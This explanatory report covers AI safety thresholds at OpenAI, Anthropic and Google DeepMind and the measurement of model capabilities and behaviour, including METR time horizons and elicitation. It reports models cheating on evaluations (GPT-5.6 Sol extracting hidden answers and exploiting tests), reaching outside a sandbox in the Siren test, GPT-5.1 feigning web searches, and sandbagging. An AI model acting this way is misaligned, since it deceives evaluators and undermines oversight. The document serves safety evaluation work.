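OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes that AI companies base shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

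Perplexity comes closer to ability than compute does, because it falls when a developer learns to train more efficiently. But according to InfoCom, a Greek outlet that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because models divide text differently. A model that predicts a word in two halves, each with a probability of 1/2, has a perplexity of 2 per piece, while a model that predicts the whole word with a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, though both considered the word equally likely. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but the values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

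OpenAI suggests that passing the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or software can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It doesn't propose a figure for that threshold.

### Capability thresholds at three companies

A capability threshold is more directly connected to harm. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then asks what minimum abilities the model would need for each. However, someone has to measure those abilities, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

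METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by December 2025. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The law encourages this approach but doesn't set the thresholds itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

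#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, has two levels in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
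| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

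If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must secure it during development and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. A model rated High in self-improvement requires only the security controls. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

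OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because small increases can add up across models. If each of seven successive models raised a novice's chance of making a weapon by a fifth over the previous one, no single step would look alarming, but the chance would more than triple, since 1.2<sup>7</sup> is about 3.6.

OpenAI's framework tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria keep the list short, but they exclude any danger that nobody can yet measure, however serious. OpenAI puts some of these dangers on a separate research list, including sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real conditions. If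 OpenAI finds sandbagging, it must either overcome the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

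At CB-1, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections that include filters on dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users and measures against theft of the weights. At CB-2, it will extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise governments on how to detect the most likely threats. Under its stricter recommendations for the industry, developers would need a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the model, including by stealing it. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unless its competitors do the same.

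Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Two years of such progress in one would be a factor of 81, rather than 18. Reaching the threshold calls for unusually ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of AI development inside the company, systematic checks of the models' behaviour and an external review.

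If automation tripled the pace of progress for a year, it would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires either a fivefold speedup or what OpenAI judges to be a superhuman research agent. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with 2024, while Anthropic compares it with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI.

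Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends on access as well as ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The example agent could cross this threshold without retraining if a government started using it to manage secret files.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind sets thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without mitigations. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment. For example, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources help that would add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

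According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before launching a model externally if the model has reached a relevant capability level. For advanced AI research abilities, it also does this before large-scale internal use. The framework has a newer level for harmful manipulation, which applies when someone could use a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" to detect less extreme risks sooner.

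None of these thresholds uses AGI as its trigger. OpenAI's mission statement refers to AGI, and Google DeepMind writes of progress toward it, but a model would reach their thresholds by being able to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, whether or not it was called AGI. Even the "AGI Readiness Policy" from the AI start-up Magic uses thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI research and autonomous replication.

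### How early the warning has to come

A threshold is of little use if the developer needs another six months to build the safeguards it calls for. Suppose the developer of the example agent wants new safeguards in place by the time the agent's time horizon reaches 16 hours. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes half the time. If T is the threshold, L the time needed to build the safeguards and D the time in which the horizon doubles, work must begin at a warning level of

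W = T ÷ 2<sup>L/D</sup>

If the safeguards take six months to build and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon will double one and a half times before they are ready. The warning level is therefore 16 ÷ 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 5.7 hours. Recent estimates of the doubling time go as low as 89 days, which would lower the warning level to about 3.9 hours.

The developer also has to allow for the time between tests. A model could pass the warning level the day after one test, and nobody would know until the next. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its own interval from three months to six, because rushed tests were bringing out less of its models' ability. In the worst case, an interval of that length doubles the lead time the example agent's developer needs:

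| Lead time | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 89 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months to build | 5.7 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 6 months to build, tests every 2 months | 4.0 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 6 months to build, tests every 6 months | 2.0 hours | 0.9 hours |

If the developer overestimates the doubling time, its safeguards may not be ready when they are needed. For example, if it starts work at 5.7 hours because it expects four-month doublings, but the real figure is 89 days, the agent will reach 16 hours after about 134 days and the safeguards will be about seven weeks late. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but abilities jump with each new model.

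Anthropic found this kind of forecast difficult. Its early policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with six times as much effective compute became dangerous. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), the tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer and the company's techniques couldn't predict it with confidence, so the company relied on rough estimates. It thought the danger was minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

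A developer can compensate for bad forecasts by acting before it is certain that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with frontier AI laws, treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It also describes cases in which OpenAI treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company was "unable to rule out" that the model had done so. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced such a case on 7 August, 25 days before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating.

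Twenty-five days is not long enough to rebuild a research network. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but that on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. If the warning comes too late, a developer can keep to its threshold only by stopping work.

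### Thresholds on risk

A risk threshold limits how often harm may happen. The example agent, for instance, must take no more than one harmful action outside its task in 10 million tasks. Such a threshold is appealing because it applies to the harm itself, whatever the cause.

Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), take nuclear power as their model. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 10<sup>−4</sup> deaths per person per year, which is roughly the ordinary risk people accept in daily life. His target for designers was 10<sup>−8</sup>. (The passage they quote also gives this target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which would be 10<sup>−7</sup>.)

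Suppose the example agent's 10 million users are the only people it could kill, and it does 10 billion tasks a year. Starr's upper limit would allow 1,000 deaths a year, or one per 10 million tasks. His design target would allow one death every ten years, or one per 100 billion tasks. The upper limit is the rate the developer chose for harms someone can put right within a few days. Nobody would accept an office assistant that killed 1,000 people a year, so the developer can't simply adopt a limit from the power industry.

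Engineers have similar scales for individual safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a table of "safety integrity levels", which rank protective systems by how often they fail when needed. A level 1 system fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times, while a level 4 system fails between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times. The example agent's scaffolding, which must stop 99 of every 100 harmful attempts, would be on the border between levels 1 and 2. The developer may decide that this is enough when the harm is lost spreadsheets, but engineers can demand far more reliable protection where lives are at stake.

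AI companies use numerical thresholds for harm mainly to decide which harms to consider. OpenAI's compliance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident, which are the same figures as in SB 53. The threshold in its Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would therefore count under the compliance framework but probably not under the Preparedness Framework.

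Neither figure limits how likely the harm may be. OpenAI won't deploy a model unless the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", but it doesn't say what probability of harm is acceptable. For an attack that would kill 10,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 means 100 expected deaths a year, while a chance of 1 in a million means one expected death a century. Careful people could disagree about which level is acceptable, and they couldn't settle the disagreement using the published thresholds.

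### Who decides what is safe enough

This missing number is central to Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism of AI companies. They argue that a society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers should then show whether a system stays within that limit. Starr held that in a democracy a technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk. AI companies also choose the threshold and decide whether their own product meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West think this sets a lower standard than the one for nuclear power even during the Cold War, and that companies use talk of a race with China to excuse it.

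They are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure, where they want tests tied to a particular use. They object to claims like "the model will not cause large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the terms or quantified them. They also criticise an earlier Google DeepMind framework because it sets a target based on a safety case. In their view, a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody else has already set.

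They also reject average human performance as the standard. AI systems fail differently from people, so an equal error rate doesn't mean equal harm. For instance, clerks make their errors at different times, whereas one faulty update to the example agent could cause hundreds of errors in an afternoon.

It is hard to show that AI thresholds are weaker than nuclear ones, because most of them measure a model's capabilities rather than the risk of harm. "Can help a novice make a weapon" can't be ranked against a limit of 10<sup>−4</sup> deaths a year. A developer could set a very cautious capability threshold and then adopt excellent safeguards. The stronger criticism is that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has, because the standard for the safeguards is a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

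A developer could reply that a precise number would suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. Nuclear engineers can build up an estimate from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no such records exist for biological attacks planned with a language model. Microsoft makes a related argument in its policy, that qualitative thresholds leave room for judgement while understanding of these risks is still developing. This uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range instead of a single figure, but it doesn't explain why the company that profits from the model should decide how much risk is acceptable.

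Elected lawmakers have taken over a small part of that decision. California's legislature set the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in SB 53, which it passed several months after Khlaaf and Myers West published their paper, but it left the capability thresholds to developers. Anthropic agrees that third parties should ideally judge whether a developer's arguments are adequate. It also maintains that if only careful companies hold back, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may well be true, but any competing company can make the same argument, and it is close to the reasoning that Khlaaf and Myers West distrust. OpenAI likewise describes how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer", but InfoCom points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

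#### Whether the thresholds measure danger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, asks whether the thresholds would work even if everyone agreed on who should set them. She treats a company's safety levels as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers it from test scores and from attempts to misuse the model. The levels should be reliable, meaning that different assessors put the same model at the same level, and valid, meaning that the level reflects the real danger.

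Kasirzadeh's main example was the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023. It considered models one at a time, although several models that are each below a threshold could be dangerous together. It counted only catastrophes that a model caused directly, which would leave out an arms race that AI helped to start. Its highest safety levels had no definitions yet. It set the threshold for a catastrophe at thousands of deaths without explanation, and she warned that a company could argue for a higher number to put its model at a lower level. The policy also relied heavily on red teaming, which can find only the problems that testers think to look for.

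Anthropic has since changed much of this. It now publishes Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models and plans to have outsiders review them. In its recommendations for the industry, it has replaced numbered safety levels with a call for a strong argument that a model is safe. This avoids the problem of undefined levels but makes reliability harder to achieve. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. In February 2026 it acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold had become more difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, rather than relying on those judgements alone.

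Khlaaf and Myers West want explicit numbers, while Kasirzadeh shows how easily a company can benefit from choosing a number without justifying it. These criticisms are compatible, so the example agent's developer needs to publish its threshold of 1 in 10 million along with its reasons for choosing it.

Kasirzadeh also asks what should happen when a developer classifies a dangerous model at too low a level. She suggests making developers financially responsible for the accuracy of their classifications, and she wants larger safety margins at the higher levels. Without some penalty, developers have an incentive to rate their models too low, since rating them too high means paying for unnecessary safeguards, while other people may bear most of the harm from a low rating.

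## Measuring what the system can do

The developer of the example agent can't compare it with a capability threshold until somebody has measured its abilities. Suppose the developer has adopted OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The testers must then find out whether the agent, working alone, could take over the computer network of a firm with 200 employees.

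### From a harm to a score

The testers can't attack a real firm, so they build a mock network and give the agent a task for each stage of the attack: gaining access to one computer, obtaining an employee's password, reaching a more important machine and copying the customer database. Each task has an outcome that software can check. For the last task, the testers might hide a random string of characters in the database and see whether the agent reports it.

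A score of seven tasks out of twelve means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are, so the testers also pay security professionals to attempt them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the nonprofit METR, describes how METR does this. It hires people with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 2, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is about 5 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 7.3.

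This method may understate the length of the hardest tasks because it leaves out people who give up, who would probably have taken the longest. METR still expects its estimates to be too long overall, because its professionals come to each task without background and take longer than someone who works on the same code every day.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a system's full ability. They choose the scaffolding, write advice for the agent, fix faults unrelated to ability, and give the agent enough computing power to finish its tasks. A model's refusal to hack doesn't show whether it could, so testers may ask for a version that doesn't refuse. METR makes these adjustments on a small set of practice tasks, then measures the model on a separate, larger set to avoid tuning the scaffolding to the tasks that produce the score.

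METR runs each task six times. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated, and the testers check whether the model ran out of computing power. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

The developer then compares the result with the threshold. Suppose the agent completes every stage at least once, but never the whole attack in a single run. Under OpenAI's wording, it hasn't reached High. But better memory or a better way to keep track of its plan might be enough for it to complete the attack in one run, and users will have months to find such an improvement, so a cautious developer would start work on the safeguards.

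### What a pass or a failure establishes

If an agent takes over a mock network even once in testing, it has that ability, at least on networks like the mock one. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart, two MIRI researchers, conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound. They point out that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance.

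Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo. On a test of exploiting one common type of software flaw, the model at first succeeded with only 5%. Another team then gave the model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

Changing the scaffolding doesn't always matter this much. When METR moved its tests to a new software platform, it measured five models on both platforms, and the changes in their time horizons ranged from a 35% fall to a 34% rise. An assessor can so learn something about the likely error by retesting older models with the newest tools and measuring how much their scores rise. If retesting typically triples a score, a new model's score of 10% below the threshold doesn't show that its capability is below the threshold.

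Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about testing for misuse than about testing systems that act on their own. To assess misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that an attacker could find, and they may have advantages over attackers, such as access to a model without safety training or permission to train it further for the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. A government with its own specialists may also find abilities that the testers miss.

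A system that pursues its own aims might use abilities that no tester found. It might also deliberately perform badly in tests. Further training can counter this where people can supply examples of the right answer, but they can't supply examples of kinds of attack they haven't discovered.

The researchers also question the warning levels that developers set below their thresholds. A warning level works only if a milder, measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one, but a single advance could produce both at once. If the example agent fails at long attacks only because it loses track of what it has done, a better memory might improve its scores on the warning test and the full attack in the same week.

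Failures still provide some evidence of what an agent can't do. If skilled testers spend a month helping the agent and it still can't complete tasks that take a professional five minutes, it is very unlikely to complete an attack that would take the professional 20 hours. A failure is much less informative when the agent nearly succeeds, and near misses are increasingly common among capable models.

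### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon, the measure used for the example agent's 16-hour threshold, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people anywhere from seconds to many hours to complete.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

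P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P is the model's chance of completing it, and k determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Fitting the curve means finding the h and k that best match the results.

Suppose the fit for the example agent gives a horizon of 4 hours and a k of 1. The agent would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

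The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone using such a model for a break-in could gain a lot from a hundred attempts at a task in the mixed group, but would probably gain little from repeating one that the model always fails.

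#### Values and doubling times

METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. The table gives the results for five models, together with the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported after she joined METR:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
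| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In early March, after these measurements, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so its current values differ somewhat.

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. METR's January estimates were 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. Over a year, the slowest rate would multiply the horizon by about 3.6 and the fastest by about 17. The fastest rate is the most relevant to next year's models, but it relies on the fewest measurements.

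METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be about a tenfold increase in a year. These figures are second-hand and lack the uncertainty intervals an assessor would want.

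A rough estimate of the horizon can be good enough for a decision if all the plausible values lead to the same answer. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step from its predecessor in terms of automated research and escape from human control. An error of an hour or two would hardly have affected that judgment. For later models the range was far wider, and its upper end was much more worrying.

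### Too few long tasks

A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so testers need both tasks it usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. If the model completes almost every task, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones. METR's January set had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

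The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The example agent's developer wanted its new safeguards in place by the time the agent reached a 16-hour horizon, so METR's test would have become unreliable when the developer most needed it.

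#### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating created a further problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffolding. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored these runs:

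| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the implausible upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

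A model that copies the answer hasn't done the task, so counting the run as a success overstates its programming ability. But counting it as a failure may understate that ability, since the model may have been able to do the work and found an easier way. In a test of hacking, breaking into the scoring system is itself evidence of hacking ability.

If the example agent produced these results, it would be below its 16-hour threshold under METR's usual rule and far above it under the other two. The developer could repair the tasks, state more clearly what the agent may not do, and rerun them, since METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats. Until then, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed because it can't rule that out.

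METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. It therefore concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

### Novices in a laboratory

A time horizon describes a model working alone, but the thresholds for biological weapons mostly concern how much a model helps a person. Testers therefore have to compare people who have that help with people who don't. In a randomised laboratory trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology procedures. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

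These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the groups differed by a single success. By a rough calculation, the true effect of AI help could be anywhere from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. The results show no sign of a large benefit, but they are also consistent with AI nearly doubling a novice's chances. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

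The trial has an advantage over any written test because the novices had to do the laboratory work themselves. A model can answer questions about a procedure correctly and still be of little help to someone who contaminates the sample. The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology exams do not lead directly to laboratory success.

The trial provides much less evidence about a 2026 model, or about someone with a year of training. A group with a serious purpose might also keep trying for longer than volunteers would. A trial of this kind could use OpenAI's 2021 baseline by restricting what the control group may consult.

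### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Because the steps build on one another, the exercise tests whether an agent can remember what it has found, choose what to do next and recover from mistakes, which separate hacking puzzles don't test. Testers can also measure progress by counting the steps completed, even before any model can finish.

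Suppose an agent stops at its first failure and has the same chance of success at every step:

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

The agent in the first row completes 9 steps on average, which its 3% rate of complete attacks doesn't show. Real steps aren't equally hard. An agent may stop at step 12 in every run because it lacks one skill, and it could get much further once it learns that skill.

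An agent that completes the simulated attack can connect the stages without a person's help. Whether the agent would succeed against a real company depends on conditions that a simulation may leave out, such as staff who notice strange activity and shut down the affected machines. A model that fails the exercise could still help a skilled criminal who takes over at the difficult steps.

### More abilities than tests

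The example agent's testers have now examined one harm. The same agent might also help with fraud, stalking, poisons or the theft of trade secrets, and each needs its own tasks, experts and human baselines. METR's evaluations take one to two weeks each. At that pace, one team running one evaluation at a time would complete between 5 and 11 in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. More teams could test for more dangers, but only those that somebody had thought of.

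Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that is also trained on genomes and might identify biological threats that people have missed. No expert would have written a test for those threats. The volunteers who helped measure the example agent's breadth might notice some unexpected abilities, so the developer can ask them to report anything the agent does surprisingly well.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this was happening in 2024. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, which tests practical knowledge of biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview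 scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts.

Once a model saturates a biology test, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is unable to cause serious harm. The score doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, since passing an exam is much easier than making a weapon. Building a harder test may take longer than the old one remained useful.

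### Broad indices and tests for one harm

One way to cope with saturation is to combine many tests into an index, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Once every model has mastered the easy tests, the hard ones still separate them. Training for a single test also does little to raise the overall score.

An index can also measure the pace of progress, which a test for one harm can't. Anthropic needs such a measure because its threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the normal pace. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may or may not have doubled. METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.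 Outsiders can't check the estimate of the pace because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree adds the same amount of heat. Suppose three models released a year apart score 40, 50 and 60 on an index, which looks like steady progress. Another index that squares each score and divides the result by 100 would give 16, 25 and 36. It ranks the models identically, but the gains are now 9 and 11, so progress seems to accelerate. Any claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore depends on the index.

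An index may also rise because of abilities that have little to do with the harm in question. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can rely on automatic checks. METR's November update included work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

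#### Test scores and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A model with a 40-hour horizon, on a curve with a k of 1, would complete a three-hour task about 93% of the time.

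The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that AI models reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR's professionals are new to each task and so take longer than a company's own researchers would. But Naam is probably right that well-defined tasks are a poor guide to how soon AI will automate research.

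His argument is less reassuring about hacking. Research requires someone to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing, while an agent trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether it has succeeded. An attacker also needs only one success and can ignore failed attempts, whereas a researcher has to check every result. Clean, automatically scored tasks may therefore overstate how much of OpenAI's research an agent could do but still be a reasonable guide to its ability to break into a network.

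Tests for a specific harm are a better basis for choosing safeguards than the index, because they measure the ability that the safeguard has to contain. A new hacking tool could make the example agent far more dangerous without raising its index. The developer can use the index to decide when to test again. If a new version's index rises by more than a set amount, the testers repeat every harm-specific evaluation, including those the last version failed by a wide margin. They also need to repeat them whenever the agent gains a tool, regardless of the index.

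## Predicting how the system will behave in use

A hacking test shows whether the example agent could break into a firm's network, but not how often it would do so unasked. The developer requires that the model attempt a harmful action outside its authorised task at most once in 100,000 tasks. To find out whether it will meet that requirement, the developer has to forecast its behaviour on tasks that users haven't yet given it.

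### Different tests for ability and behaviour

The help that testers give a system in a capability evaluation would invalidate a behaviour evaluation. If testers urged the system in a hundred ways to look for passwords and it did so once, they would learn very little about how often it looks for passwords while sorting a user's email. To estimate that, they need to count how often it does so in tasks that resemble ordinary use, with the instructions and permissions that users give.

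A model's behavior can change a great deal with its instructions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a test that gives Claude models routine work in a simulated sandbox with deliberate weaknesses and places something useful outside it. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models looked or reached outside the sandbox 21 to 32% of the time, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. The models were equally able to leave the sandbox in both cases, so a capability evaluation would not have revealed the difference.

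### Three weaknesses of ordinary behaviour tests

Most behaviour evaluations use prompts that somebody wrote or selected expecting the system to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) gives three reasons why such tests are poor predictors of behaviour in use.

One problem with safety tests is narrow coverage, since testers write prompts for the faults they have thought of. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, which the researchers call calculator hacking. Testers probably wouldn't have written a test for that before seeing it happen. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists other common gaps. Test sets are often small and repetitive, use only English, and stop after a single exchange.

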